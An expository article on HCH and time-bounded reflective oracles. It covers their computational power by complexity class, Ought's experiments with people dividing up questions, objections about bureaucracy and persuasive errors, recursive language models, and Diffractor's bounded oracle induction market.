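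*On the Complexity of Problems on Tree-structured Graphs* (Bodlaender, Groenland and colleagues, 2022) states Ruzzo's theorem for trees of polynomial size. An alternating machine with such a tree can solve the same problems as a nondeterministic machine with the same amount of memory, polynomial time and an extra stack. If the memory is also polynomial, those are the problems in NP, whereas Hugh can solve only those in P with a polynomial budget. This is because Ruzzo's tree leaves out guesses that fail, while every copy of Hugh who tries a guess counts against his budget. With an exponential budget, Hugh can try all the guesses, and both models can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The paper also proves a version of the step that divides a tree into smaller pieces, which is the idea behind the game.

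### Asking about one square at a time

If nothing limits the size of the tree, weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP. Evan Hubinger proved this in 2020 while comparing proposals for training AI systems. He assumed that the human could solve exactly the problems in P and that training produced a perfect model. In his terms, a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes any such model answer correctly. His results are lower bounds, so a proposal might solve more problems than he proved.

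In his first post, Hubinger claimed only PSPACE for weak HCH because he used the relay, in which the whole memory has to fit into a question. In the same post, he reached EXP for market making, a different proposal in which one model predicts what a human will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. He later agreed with a reader that he had understated what HCH could do, and published a proof that adapted the method he had used for market making.

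A program that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape, too long for any copy to read. Hubinger's copies instead ask what one square of the tape held at one moment. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had used the same idea for alternating machines in *Alternation* (1981). They insert the machine's state as an extra symbol just before the symbol under its head, so that one row of symbols describes the whole machine. Each symbol then depends on only four symbols in the row one step earlier.

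Suppose a copy receives the question "What is symbol 57 after 1,204 steps?" It asks for symbols 56 to 59 after 1,203 steps and uses the machine's rules to work out the answer. A copy asked about step 0 can read the symbol from the original input. If the machine always writes its answer in the same place, Hugh only has to ask about that place at the end of the computation.

The questions stay short because the copies write the step and position numbers in digits. In a computation of 2^100 steps, about 10^30, each of these numbers takes about 100 binary digits. But the tree is enormous. If every copy asks four questions, going back 20 steps takes 1,466,015,503,701 calls, compared with 21 for a relay. With an exponential budget, this method can go back only polynomially many steps, so it needs a tree with no limit.

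Many of these calls repeat the same question, which is why HCH can't go beyond EXP when every chain of questions ends. There are only exponentially many short questions, so a program can list them all in a table. It goes through the table repeatedly, filling in Hugh's answer wherever the replies he needs are already there. Each pass adds at least one answer until the table is full, so this takes exponential time. Chandra and colleagues use a similar table to show that alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve only problems in EXP.

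Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a similar result for language models that can call themselves. Their model can process only a limited amount of text at once, but it can call a fresh copy of itself on a subtask and get back only the answer. With unlimited levels of calls, it can solve exactly the problems solvable in time exponential in that text limit. With a constant number of levels, it can solve only problems that need no more memory than the limit. The first case may require exponentially many levels, and repeated calls add computation unless the system stores their results.

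Pointers let strong HCH solve problems outside EXP. Hubinger's copies store a Turing machine's tape as a chain of notes, each with one symbol and a pointer to the next note. A copy receives pointers to the notes on either side of the machine's head, carries out one step by reading one note and writing another, and passes the updated pointers to the next copy. The question stays short however long the tape becomes, so Hugh can solve every decidable problem. If every chain of consultations ends, he can't solve any others, because a program could carry out the whole process.

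### Two theorems about the time-bounded oracle

Diffractor proved two results about the time-bounded oracle in *resource limited reflective oracles*. The first is that, for some constant c, a program with time c·f(n) and an oracle with the same limit can solve any problem that takes f(n) memory. The proof uses a relay of programs. It is sound, though one reader found it unclear and its notation changes partway through. If f is polynomial, the result covers PSPACE.

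Diffractor's other theorem covers any problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in time f(n), provided that f is quick to compute. A program makes the machine's guesses by flipping coins, and one query tests whether the program accepts with a probability above a tiny threshold, which must be smaller than the probability of any single sequence of guesses. The oracle then answers 1 if at least one sequence leads to acceptance and 0 if none does. When f is a polynomial, one query is therefore enough to solve any problem in NP.

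Hubinger's method improves on both results when f is polynomial. A program can find out what a square held by querying the oracle about the four earlier symbols, and each such program runs only briefly. The oracle must therefore answer correctly about all of them, so it is at least as powerful as EXP.

Diffractor gave no upper bound, but we can get a rough one from the system of equations and inequalities that describes the oracle's answers. For a polynomial time limit, this system is exponentially large. John Canny proved in 1988 that a program can decide whether such a system has a solution using memory polynomial in the system's size. So exponential memory is enough to solve any problem that a program can solve no matter which correct time-bounded oracle it uses. This leaves a gap between exponential time and exponential memory. The table method doesn't close it, because the oracle also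 has to answer questions that depend on their own answers.

### Can HCH and the oracle replace each other?

Demski treated HCH and the bounded oracle as interchangeable, so each should be able to do the other's work.

In one direction, the program that simulates Hugh already turns HCH into a computation with an oracle. The only problems are small sampling errors and the number of queries. If Hugh is deterministic, a yes/no question takes one query with the threshold 1/2, but a longer reply takes one query per bit, which quickly uses up a call budget. A reply of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 queries. If the copy of Hugh needs an equally long reply from the level below, each of those queries leads to 8,000 more, for a total of 64 million at the lower level.

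In the other direction, people carry out the oracle program by hand, and when it queries the oracle about a program M, a copy works through M. This works if M never flips a coin. If M does, the copy reports the result of a single run, whereas the oracle's answer depends on the probability across all possible runs.

A single oracle query can solve satisfiability, a standard problem in NP. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is satisfiable because it is true when a and c are both true. Let M set each of n variables by flipping a coin and output 1 if the formula comes out true. If some choice works, M outputs 1 with probability at least 2^−n. If none does, the probability is 0. A query with the threshold 2^−(n+1) therefore determines with certainty whether the formula is satisfiable.

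With 20 variables, a copy who carries out M once may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding values that satisfy the formula. If only one choice of values works and 1,048,576 copies each try one at random, there is still a 37 per cent chance that they all miss it. To be certain, Hugh can ask one copy about the formula with the first variable set to true and another about it with that variable set to false. Each copy splits on the next variable in the same way. If the formula isn't satisfiable and no copy notices this early, the tree uses 2,097,151 calls.

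When the tree has no limit, this difference disappears. People can work out the probability that any program outputs 1 by asking about both results of each coin flip and averaging the replies. If every chain of calls ends, HCH and the time-bounded oracle can both solve exactly the problems in EXP, and Demski's claim is correct.

It fails when we add the call budget, which is part of his own description of the oracle. The gap is even wider for formulas that must hold for every value of some variables. An example is the question "Is there a value of a such that, for every value of b, some value of c makes the formula true?" Such questions, with any number of variables, are among the hardest in PSPACE.

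A chain of programs can decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, with one oracle query each. Each program sets one variable by flipping a coin, then queries the oracle about the program that sets the next. A threshold of 1/4 tests whether at least one value of a variable makes the rest of the formula true, and a threshold of 3/4 tests whether both do. For 20 variables, a budget of 21 is enough, including the program that makes the first query. People in HCH who split the question on each variable may need 2,097,151 calls.

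A budgeted oracle can solve every problem in PSPACE with a polynomial budget, while HCH needs an exponential one. With an exponential budget, the oracle can solve every problem in EXP. To check what a square on a Turing machine's tape held at a given step, one program randomly guesses the four earlier symbols that determine it, and another program randomly picks one of those guesses to check. Each run then makes one call instead of four, so the budget can cover exponentially many steps.

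| Limit on calls | HCH with a deterministic Hugh | Oracle with coin-flipping programs |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | P | PSPACE |
| Exponential | PSPACE | EXP |
| None, but every chain ends | EXP | EXP |

The oracle has this advantage because its budget covers only the calls in a single run, while its answer depends on all the runs. Demski didn't say how to count calls. If we counted the calls in every possible run, the chain of 20 programs would use as many calls as the tree of people. But the satisfiability query would still count as one call, because M makes no calls of its own, so the gap would remain unless P = NP.

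Limiting queries to simulations of Hugh doesn't remove the gap either, since Hugh can flip coins too. The model has to control how he uses the oracle. He learns what one copy would say if he hears only a sampled reply, but if he can choose the threshold himself, he can detect an answer that only one copy in a million would give.

### Whether the proofs apply to people

One reader objected to Hubinger's assumption that the human can solve every problem in P. The reader could solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and memory. Another reader added that a problem can be in P even if nobody knows how to solve it. A program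 that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but nobody can write it without first finding the proof.

This objection is correct if we read the results literally. If Hugh always has an hour and his questions never exceed 100 characters, there are finitely many possible questions, and a program could look up every answer in a table. We can't use complexity theory to distinguish one such HCH from another. The theorems apply only to an imaginary series of Hughs who get more time as their questions get longer.

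In the same discussion, a defender of the proofs replied that they show how a scheme can turn a weak ability into a stronger one. The defender compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy under ideal conditions. Those conditions never hold in practice, but such a proof is still a reason to trust the algorithm more. Hubinger also described his results as something like analogies that indicate how powerful each proposal is in theory.

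On this reading, the proof for HCH is less informative than the earlier one for debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In the debate proof, the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge can settle it, as they are meant to do in practice. In the HCH proof, the copies look up symbols in a table of rules, and nobody expects them to solve real problems that way. The proof shows that short questions and short working periods don't prevent HCH from solving very hard problems, but it gives no evidence that people would find useful lemmas.

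One critic also argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice, so no trained system will match the ideal that these proofs describe. Arguments that HCH is safe often concern the same ideal, so they wouldn't show that the trained system is safe. Hubinger agreed that such arguments don't automatically apply to real models, but he didn't count this against the proposals. He thought researchers need to find guarantees that hold even when training falls short of the ideal.

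Yang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to solve satisfiability puzzles by setting one variable at a time and calling itself on the simpler puzzle that remained. It answered 98 per cent of easy puzzles and 95 per cent of medium ones correctly. On hard puzzles, which were not in its training data, it scored 64 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The same method would solve them all if carried out without mistakes. Larger models scored between 46 and 53 per cent on these puzzles, but they had no special training for the task, so this comparison doesn't show how much the recursion helped.

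Their experiment with Go on a four-by-four board is a fairer test, because they trained the same small model on the same searches in three formats. On searches longer than any in training, the version that called itself reproduced 38.5 per cent without an error. The version that wrote everything out in one sequence managed 1 per cent, and the one that could erase its working and keep summaries managed 5.6 per cent. Dividing the work among calls therefore helped considerably, although the model still made errors in most of these searches.

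## How well the model fits real people

The proofs about what HCH can compute replace Hugh with a program that already has a method for dividing the problem and never makes a mistake. A real person may not find a way to split a hard question into hour-long pieces, and will sometimes get even an easy piece wrong. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran several experiments on how well people can divide their thinking.

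### Ninety seconds per question

In late 2018, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web application in which people answer a question by asking each other sub-questions. Each session had seven to ten participants, from organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for about 50 participant-hours in total. In six sessions, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw only one question or sub-question at a time and usually had 90 seconds to work on it.

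Mosaic was close to a budgeted HCH with real people. Each question came with a time budget, and anyone who asked a sub-question could give it part of their remaining time. Participants had to decide whether to spend all their time or return what they couldn't use well, and they never agreed on a rule.

A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when the group divided it. The sessions were too short for this, so the participants solved only a few of the problems they tried. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made the pace frantic and the task harder than necessary, and it became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write. It concluded that dividing up thought seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

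In a second experiment, called Relay, programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person. The 98 people who signed up took 281 turns on 40 puzzles and solved four.

Participants spent much of their time catching up. One recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. He made the most progress when somebody had left him a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people never corrected a mistake in a single line of code.

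Relay was a weak test of whether such chains can work. The 281 turns averaged about seven per puzzle, or 70 minutes, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Most puzzles therefore got little more time than one person would have needed. Ought also noted that some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone. Copies of one good programmer would not have that problem, but they would still have to read each other's notes.

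Mechanical work is much easier to divide. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a question-answering program called Affable to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a small formal language that can describe any computation. Affable stores and reuses people's answers. Once people had answered for two short expressions, it could evaluate all others automatically. This supports Demski's claim that people in HCH can carry out any program, but they still have to know which program would answer their question.

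### Judging an argument one step at a time

By 2019, Ought had switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to judge experts' answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest answer and a malicious one.

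These trees grew too large as well. In the most extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer to the original question. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts explored only one path down the tree and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. Ought had hoped participants would discover good strategies by playing, but found that discovering them required a few people working full-time. It had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

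Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design in which experts prepared the whole argument in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be right. A claim passed only if every step passed.

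The experiment collected 2,722 judgments. Afterwards, Ought chose a cut-off for each kind of argument to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true. The table gives the results with these cut-offs.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
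| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were in effect guessing, so the arguments helped. But different judges gave very different estimates for the same step, and accuracy fell to 59 and 55 per cent with two other cut-offs for the longest arguments. Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims made a real difference, which matters because HCH needs extra levels to keep improving the answer.

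One false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, was supported by quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was too scattered through the review for any short quotation to convey. A judge could reason well about everything they were shown and still reach the wrong conclusion. A copy of Hugh who receives a short question can be misled in the same way.

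Ought hoped to show later that deeper arguments gave more accurate results. In response to the announcement by Owain Evans, one of the researchers, a reader asked what had happened to the work and what this implied for alignment methods that depend on dividing up thought.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that everyday experience with companies should have led people to expect these results. In a piece he described as deliberately one-sided, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He wrote that most people in real bureaucracies are honest and want to help, yet bureaucracies still work badly.

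Wentworth thinks attempts to divide problems among people fail because good interfaces are scarce. An interface here is a way of dividing a problem so that the people working on one part need to know little about the others. Production lines have good interfaces, but people are bad at inventing them for new problems. For example, a business owner knows what they need from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner with legal expertise to write a much better contract than the two together. HCH has to divide every sub-question as well as the original one, so a single part that nobody can divide may ruin the answer.

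Another researcher described the same problem in engineering. Ten people designing a device have to explain their work to each other constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people replaced those ten and each spent a tenth as much time on it. Copies of Hugh on separate branches have an even harder task, since they can't talk to each other.

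Wei Dai, who has long written about alignment, replied that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicts of interest among their members. Copies of one person have the same interests, and in HCH their labour is free. Wentworth answered that people also need information about what others' work costs and is worth. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who largely shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

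A member of a shared house said that during the pandemic the housemates had spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. The price saved a great deal of discussion, even though the housemates trusted each other to be honest. Hugh needs similar information when he divides a call budget, but a copy may find out that a question is hard only after starting on it, when Hugh has already set the allowance.

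Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought copies had a different advantage. An organisation has to teach its procedures to each employee, but a procedure one copy learns is available to all. This makes it worth spending far more effort on the procedure. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if HCH depends on this advantage, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now.

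Shah had also predicted that Relay would go badly. Before anyone played, he guessed that one of the puzzles would take over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 people with ten minutes each. He and Wentworth both found the poor results unsurprising, so Relay is weak evidence on their disagreement about much larger trees.

HCH is easier to defend for questions that divide easily. To choose where to buy a house, Hugh could have each copy assess one feature of one neighbourhood, such as safety or price, and have other copies compare the results. This works because he knows in advance what to compare. With the conjecture, he first has to think of useful lemmas. We can't learn from the model how good he is at this, because that depends on the program we write to simulate him.

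### One error in a million

Even if Hugh divides every question well, some copies will make mistakes. Ought points out that the more calls a process makes, the more likely it is that at least one will fail, so reliability has to grow with capability. In cousin_it's tree of 1,111,111,111 people, an error rate of one per million answers would produce about 1,100 wrong answers. If the final answer depended on every other answer being right, it would almost certainly be wrong.

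How many errors affect the final answer depends on how often people notice a wrong reply. An error at the bottom of this tree has to get past nine readers to reach the top. The table assumes that each reader catches a fixed share of the wrong replies they see and gives a wrong answer whenever they miss one.

| Share of wrong replies each reader catches | Average number of errors that reach the top |
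|---|---|
| None | 1,111 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.00001 |

Each level has ten times as many people as the one above it. If readers catch 90 per cent of errors, their checking offsets this growth, and every level contributes equally to the risk of an error at the top. If they catch fewer, most of the risk comes from the bottom.

Hugh could also ask each question three times and accept the majority answer. If the tree kept all ten levels, it would grow to about 20 trillion calls, some 18,000 times as many, because the tripling repeats at every level.

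Suppose a copy asks ten yes/no questions and takes the majority of three independent replies to each. If copies one level down answer wrongly with probability e, each majority is wrong with probability about 3e², and at least one of the ten is wrong with probability about 30e². If the copy also makes its own mistake with probability s, its answer is wrong with probability about s + 30e².

For s = 1/1,000,000, the extra term is only about 30 in a trillion, so the answer at the top is almost as reliable as a single copy. At s = 0.5 per cent, the chance of a wrong final answer is about 0.6 per cent. But at s = 2 per cent, wrong majorities become more common at each level, and the final answer is almost certain to be wrong. The change happens a little above s = 0.8 per cent, and the judges in Ought's experiments were much less reliable than this.

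All of this requires the three replies to be independent. If Hugh is deterministic, three copies given the same question give the same answer, so voting multiplies the work by 18,000 and removes no errors. If he is partly random, voting corrects his occasional slips but not the misunderstandings that every copy shares. If every copy makes the same mistake on one question in ten million, about 110 of the 1.1 billion questions in the original tree will have wrong answers however many votes he takes. Hugh could word a question in three different ways or ask for three different methods, but his copies would still make many of the same mistakes.

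A tree can also fail when each copy acts sensibly on what it sees. Ought describes a case in which only someone with a view of the whole tree could notice the problem. It suggests letting a copy turn the tree into data that other copies can inspect. But these copies would also have to work in short, separate tasks, and Ought acknowledges that they may need the same ability they are trying to repair. Demski's model has no command for turning the tree into data.

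### Language models that work in small steps

Language models are useful for studying these problems because, unlike Ought's participants, they can be exact copies of one another. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

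MAKER takes the moves one at a time and decides each by a vote among repeated calls to a language model. It solved the puzzle even under the simpler of two voting rules, in which the first answer to get three votes wins. That rule needs at least three calls per move, or about 3.1 million in total. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so later rounds added little to the cost.

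A model that got 99.9 per cent of moves right would make about 1,000 mistakes in the whole puzzle. With voting, a wrong move is chosen only if three wrong votes arrive before three right ones. If errors are independent, the probability of this is about one in 100 million, so the expected number of mistakes falls to about 0.01.

A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggested that the model's errors on those moves were correlated. The system uses a filter called red-flagging to limit the effect of such errors. Exact copies can thus be reliable enough for a very long chain, but the shared errors that threaten HCH appeared even in a simple puzzle.

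The way to divide the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi into steps was already known. The smallest disc moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on each turn in between there is only one legal move for any other disc. MAKER is therefore good evidence about reliability when someone already knows the steps, but little evidence about whether Hugh could find useful lemmas.

The models in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) are closer to weak HCH. They use the self-calling design of Yang and colleagues, in which the system keeps a separate text for each unfinished question. The model reads only the text for the question it is working on, so, like a copy of Hugh, it can't see what is happening on other branches.

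Yang and colleagues trained their small model to divide satisfiability puzzles in a particular way, but a person in HCH might have to divide a kind of problem that nobody has solved. The model's mistakes may also differ from a person's, so its error rate can't simply replace Hugh's in the calculations above. Tests like these are more informative about HCH^P, Christiano's version with a trained predictor at every level, because a language model could be that predictor.

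### Wrong answers that persuade

In the table of errors, a reader is equally likely to catch any wrong reply, but Wentworth worried about wrong replies that are unusually convincing. He imagined a copy far down the tree who ignores their question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. If the argument persuades the next reader, they pass it on.

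A large tree may produce many such messages. When two of them reach the same person, that person is more likely to pass the more persuasive one up the tree, whether or not it is true. The message that reaches the top could therefore be the most persuasive of a vast number, even if every copy is honest and does their best. A call budget doesn't prevent this.

Short replies would reduce the danger, because a copy who hears only "yes" or "no" can't be persuaded by an argument, though the reply may still be wrong. But Hugh would lose the explanations that help him judge a reply, and he could not receive a new lemma.

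A defender of HCH replied that a cautious Hugh could spend more than 99 per cent of the tree on checking. Many teams would try different approaches and criticise each other's work, as scientists do, and most attempts would fail. The defender saw no strong reason to expect this process to produce a confident wrong answer rather than an admission that the question was too hard.

There are enough people in cousin_it's tree for this. One per cent of them is 11,111,111 people, enough for a full tree of eight levels. They would do about 30,000 person-years of work, with 99 checkers for each of them. But the defender also relied on pointers to let the copies ask what an earlier question meant, and Demski's model doesn't have pointers.

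Wentworth answered that Hugh would have to know what to check. If he can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, he probably can't tell which of his checkers are competent either, and any copies he asked to choose the checkers would have the same problem. Watching the process wouldn't help either, because Hugh can't notice that it has missed an important question unless he already knows the question. The defender thought a carefully chosen team in Hugh's place, with good tools and a few weeks, might well notice enough of these gaps.

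Wentworth was more hopeful about a version in which the copies could run experiments, since a persuasive claim might then fail a test. He also expected copies of himself to watch out for persuasive messages, but he put little trust in that expectation because most people probably believe the same about themselves.

Checking works best when the evidence is in front of the checker, as it is with each line of a formal proof. In Ought's film-review experiment, an expert looked for quotations against every step of each argument. Nine false claims still passed under one of the cut-offs Ought examined, and in eight of those cases the judges failed to notice that an important piece of evidence was missing.

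## Learning to use the oracle better over time

In HCH, Hugh never gets better at his job. If he tends to pick unhelpful lemmas, so does every copy, and he will pick them again the next time he gets a similar conjecture. A real person who did this work for a year would start to notice which sub-questions were worth asking. Demski compared HCH with logical induction, which does have an account of improvement over time.

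### Prices that no trader can exploit forever

Logical induction assigns probabilities to claims that we could settle by thinking for long enough. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such claims. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from every other claim, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability make a claim at least as likely as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016).

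"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.25 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 25 cents. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proven claims, the reasoner posts new prices, and programs called traders buy and sell. On day n, each trader can run for an amount of time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if, across all outcomes that the proofs so far have not ruled out, its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a computable reasoner whose prices no such trader exploits.

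Under this requirement, every price must eventually settle, because if one kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If nobody can predict the late digits of π efficiently, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.1, since a trader could profit from any lasting difference. Self-referential claims cause no contradiction either. The price of the claim "today's price for this claim is below 0.8" approaches 0.8, much as the liar program's probability equals its threshold.

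To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the traders into one firm and set each day's prices so that the firm can earn almost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's theorem because every trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that it doesn't "think about what to think about", which is what Hugh needs to learn to do.

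### A market that consults itself

Diffractor rebuilt the market with a time-bounded oracle, and Demski calls this version bounded oracle induction. Demski treats each trader as a strategy for answering questions with the oracle. For example, one trader might look up the prices of two lemmas and bet on a conjecture whenever both are high, while another might look up different lemmas. If one strategy works better, it should gain more influence over the market's prices.

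The market on day t is itself a program, which outputs a random string of bits with one bit for each claim it covers. A 1 means that the claim is true. The claim's price is the probability that its bit is 1. To produce a string, the market does the following:

1. With probability 1/2^(t+3), it fills the string with fair coin flips and stops. This probability is 1/16 on the first day and halves every day.
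2. Otherwise, it chooses a program by flipping coins for the code, which favours short programs. It also chooses a budget, which is $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
3. It asks the oracle whether the program's earlier bets could have lost too much for this budget. If so, it uses an empty constraint, which every string satisfies, and goes to step 5.
4. It runs the program, which proposes a constraint such as "claim 5 is true" or "claims 2 and 7 are not both true". If the program takes too long, proposes something impossible or queries the oracle about anything except market prices up to that day, the market uses the empty constraint.
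5. It samples a string from its own distribution for the same day, restricted to strings that satisfy the constraint. The oracle supplies the probability of each successive bit.

Suppose the market covers a single claim on the first day. Programs with 30 per cent of the weight propose that the claim is true, programs with 10 per cent propose that it is false, and the rest propose nothing and so copy the market price. If q is the claim's price, the steps above give q = 1/32 + (15/16)(0.3 + 0.6q), so q = 5/7, or about 0.71. Among the programs that make a proposal, the weight favours the claim by three to one, which alone would give a price of 0.75, but the coin flips move the price slightly towards 1/2.

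Diffractor included the coin flips to keep every string likely enough for the oracle to estimate its probability accurately. They also make the price 1/2 when no program proposes an answer. Without them, the equation would be q = q, as it is for the Hugh who relays every reply. There can still be several solutions when programs read the price. For example, if every program proposes "true" when the price is above 1/2 and "false" when it is below, then 31/32 and 1/32 are both consistent prices on the first day.

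Because the market on day t consults itself, the construction needs the time-bounded oracle rather than the budgeted one. The oracle's time limit must also be much longer than the traders'. If traders may run for about t² steps and the market covers about t claims, the oracle must answer correctly about programs that run for roughly t⁵ steps. The budget check takes the most computation because it adds up a program's results over all the earlier days.

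Demski wrote that traders can consult the market along with many other computations, but the filter in step 4 of Diffractor's description allows questions only about the market. This restriction makes the comparison with HCH closer, because Hugh can also question only a machine that answers as he would.

The market learns through its budgets. Suppose a program's bets could at some point have left it $3 down. The budget check then makes the versions of that program with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 copy the market, and those versions together had seven-eighths of the program's weight. Every further dollar of possible loss removes half of the remaining weight. The price therefore comes to depend on the programs that have not lost much, regardless of why their strategies worked.

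### A bet at 25 cents

Traders in this market propose constraints instead of ordering shares, and Diffractor shows how to convert one into the other. Every day, a trader and the market each spread one dollar over all possible strings. Once the true string is known, the trader gets back its stake on that string divided by the market's stake on it.

Suppose a claim has a price of 0.25, and the trader proposes that it is true. The trader then bets its dollar only on strings in which the claim is true, in the same proportions as the market. Its stake on each of those strings is four times the market's. The trader gets back $4 if the claim is true, a gain of $3, and loses its dollar if the claim is false.

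At a quarter of its size, the bet gains 75 cents or loses 25 cents, the same as buying one share at 25 cents. A program can make this smaller bet by proposing the claim with probability 1/4 and the empty constraint with probability 3/4. The empty constraint copies the market's stakes, so the program always gets that part of its dollar back.

To sell a share, the trader proposes with probability 3/4 that the claim is false, and otherwise proposes nothing. It gets back $1.25 if the claim is false and 25 cents if the claim is true, so it gains 25 cents or loses 75 cents, as a seller would.

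The one-dollar limit rules out some ordinary trades. For example, the claims "this digit is even" and "this digit is odd" might each have a price of $0.60. A trader who buys a share of each pays $1.20 and is certain to get $1 back, so the real loss is 20 cents. But the conversion counts the worst case for each share separately, as if both claims could be false, which gives a loss of $1.20 and puts the trade over the limit.

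The bets also don't show what a trader believes, though they do push the price in the right direction. Suppose a trader thinks the claim priced at 0.25 has a 30 per cent chance of being true. By its estimate, a dollar on the claim returns $1.20 on average, while a dollar against it returns about 93 cents. The trader therefore does best by betting the whole dollar on the claim, as it would if it were certain. Diffractor found it slightly worrying that we can't read a strategy's actual opinion from its proposals.

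### Three theorems and two conjectures

Diffractor proved that no trader within the time limit exploits this market. The proof has three theorems and uses a "supertrader" that combines every program and budget using the weights from step 2.

- **If a trader exploits the market, a version of it with some finite budget does too.** An exploiting trader's possible losses have a limit, so a large enough budget never interferes with its bets.
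- **If a trader with a finite budget exploits the market, the supertrader does too.** The average budget is $2, so the other programs can cost the supertrader only a limited amount. Even a billionth of an unlimited profit is unlimited.
- **The supertrader does not exploit the market.** Apart from the coin flips and small errors of estimation, the market's distribution is the supertrader's own. On the first day, the market stakes at least 15/16 as much as the supertrader on every string, so the supertrader gets back at most 16/15 of a dollar.

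The supertrader can therefore gain at most 1/15 of a dollar on the first day, 1/31 on the second and 1/63 on the third. Its total gain over all days is at most about 13 cents. *Oracle Induction Proofs* shows that the estimation errors are also small enough to keep the total finite.

These results use Diffractor's kind of bet, so they don't automatically show that the market has all the properties of a logical inductor. The original proofs show that if a market lacked one of those properties, a particular trader could profit from it. Diffractor found that almost all of those traders can be converted to the new kind of bet, but two need changes because they may break the one-dollar limit. The first conjecture is that suitable replacements for these two exist, which would give bounded oracle induction all the good properties of logical induction.

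One of the two exceptions comes from a theorem that, roughly, a logical inductor's prices are not too high or too low on average if it gets timely feedback on whether enough claims are true. The other comes from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues proved, which says that conditioning a logical inductor's probabilities on a claim ψ gives a logical inductor for a theory that includes ψ.

The second exception can break the limit. Suppose ψ has a price of 0.5 and "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.45, so the price of φ given ψ is 0.9. A trader can bet against φ given ψ by selling one share of "φ and ψ" for 45 cents and spending the money on 0.9 shares of ψ. The trader can lose at most 10 cents, when both φ and ψ are true. But the conversion also counts the impossible case in which "φ and ψ" is true and ψ is false, where the trader would lose $1. If the trader made this bet ten times over, the conversion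 would count a possible loss of $10, although the trader could lose at most $1.

In this case we can avoid the problem by buying a share of "ψ but not φ" for 5 cents and selling a tenth of a share of ψ. The results are the same, and the conversion now counts a loss of only 10 cents. This works because the prices are consistent, but a logical inductor's early prices may not be. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an inductor might at first give "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12 and ψ only 0.01. A proof of the conjecture would have to deal with such cases.

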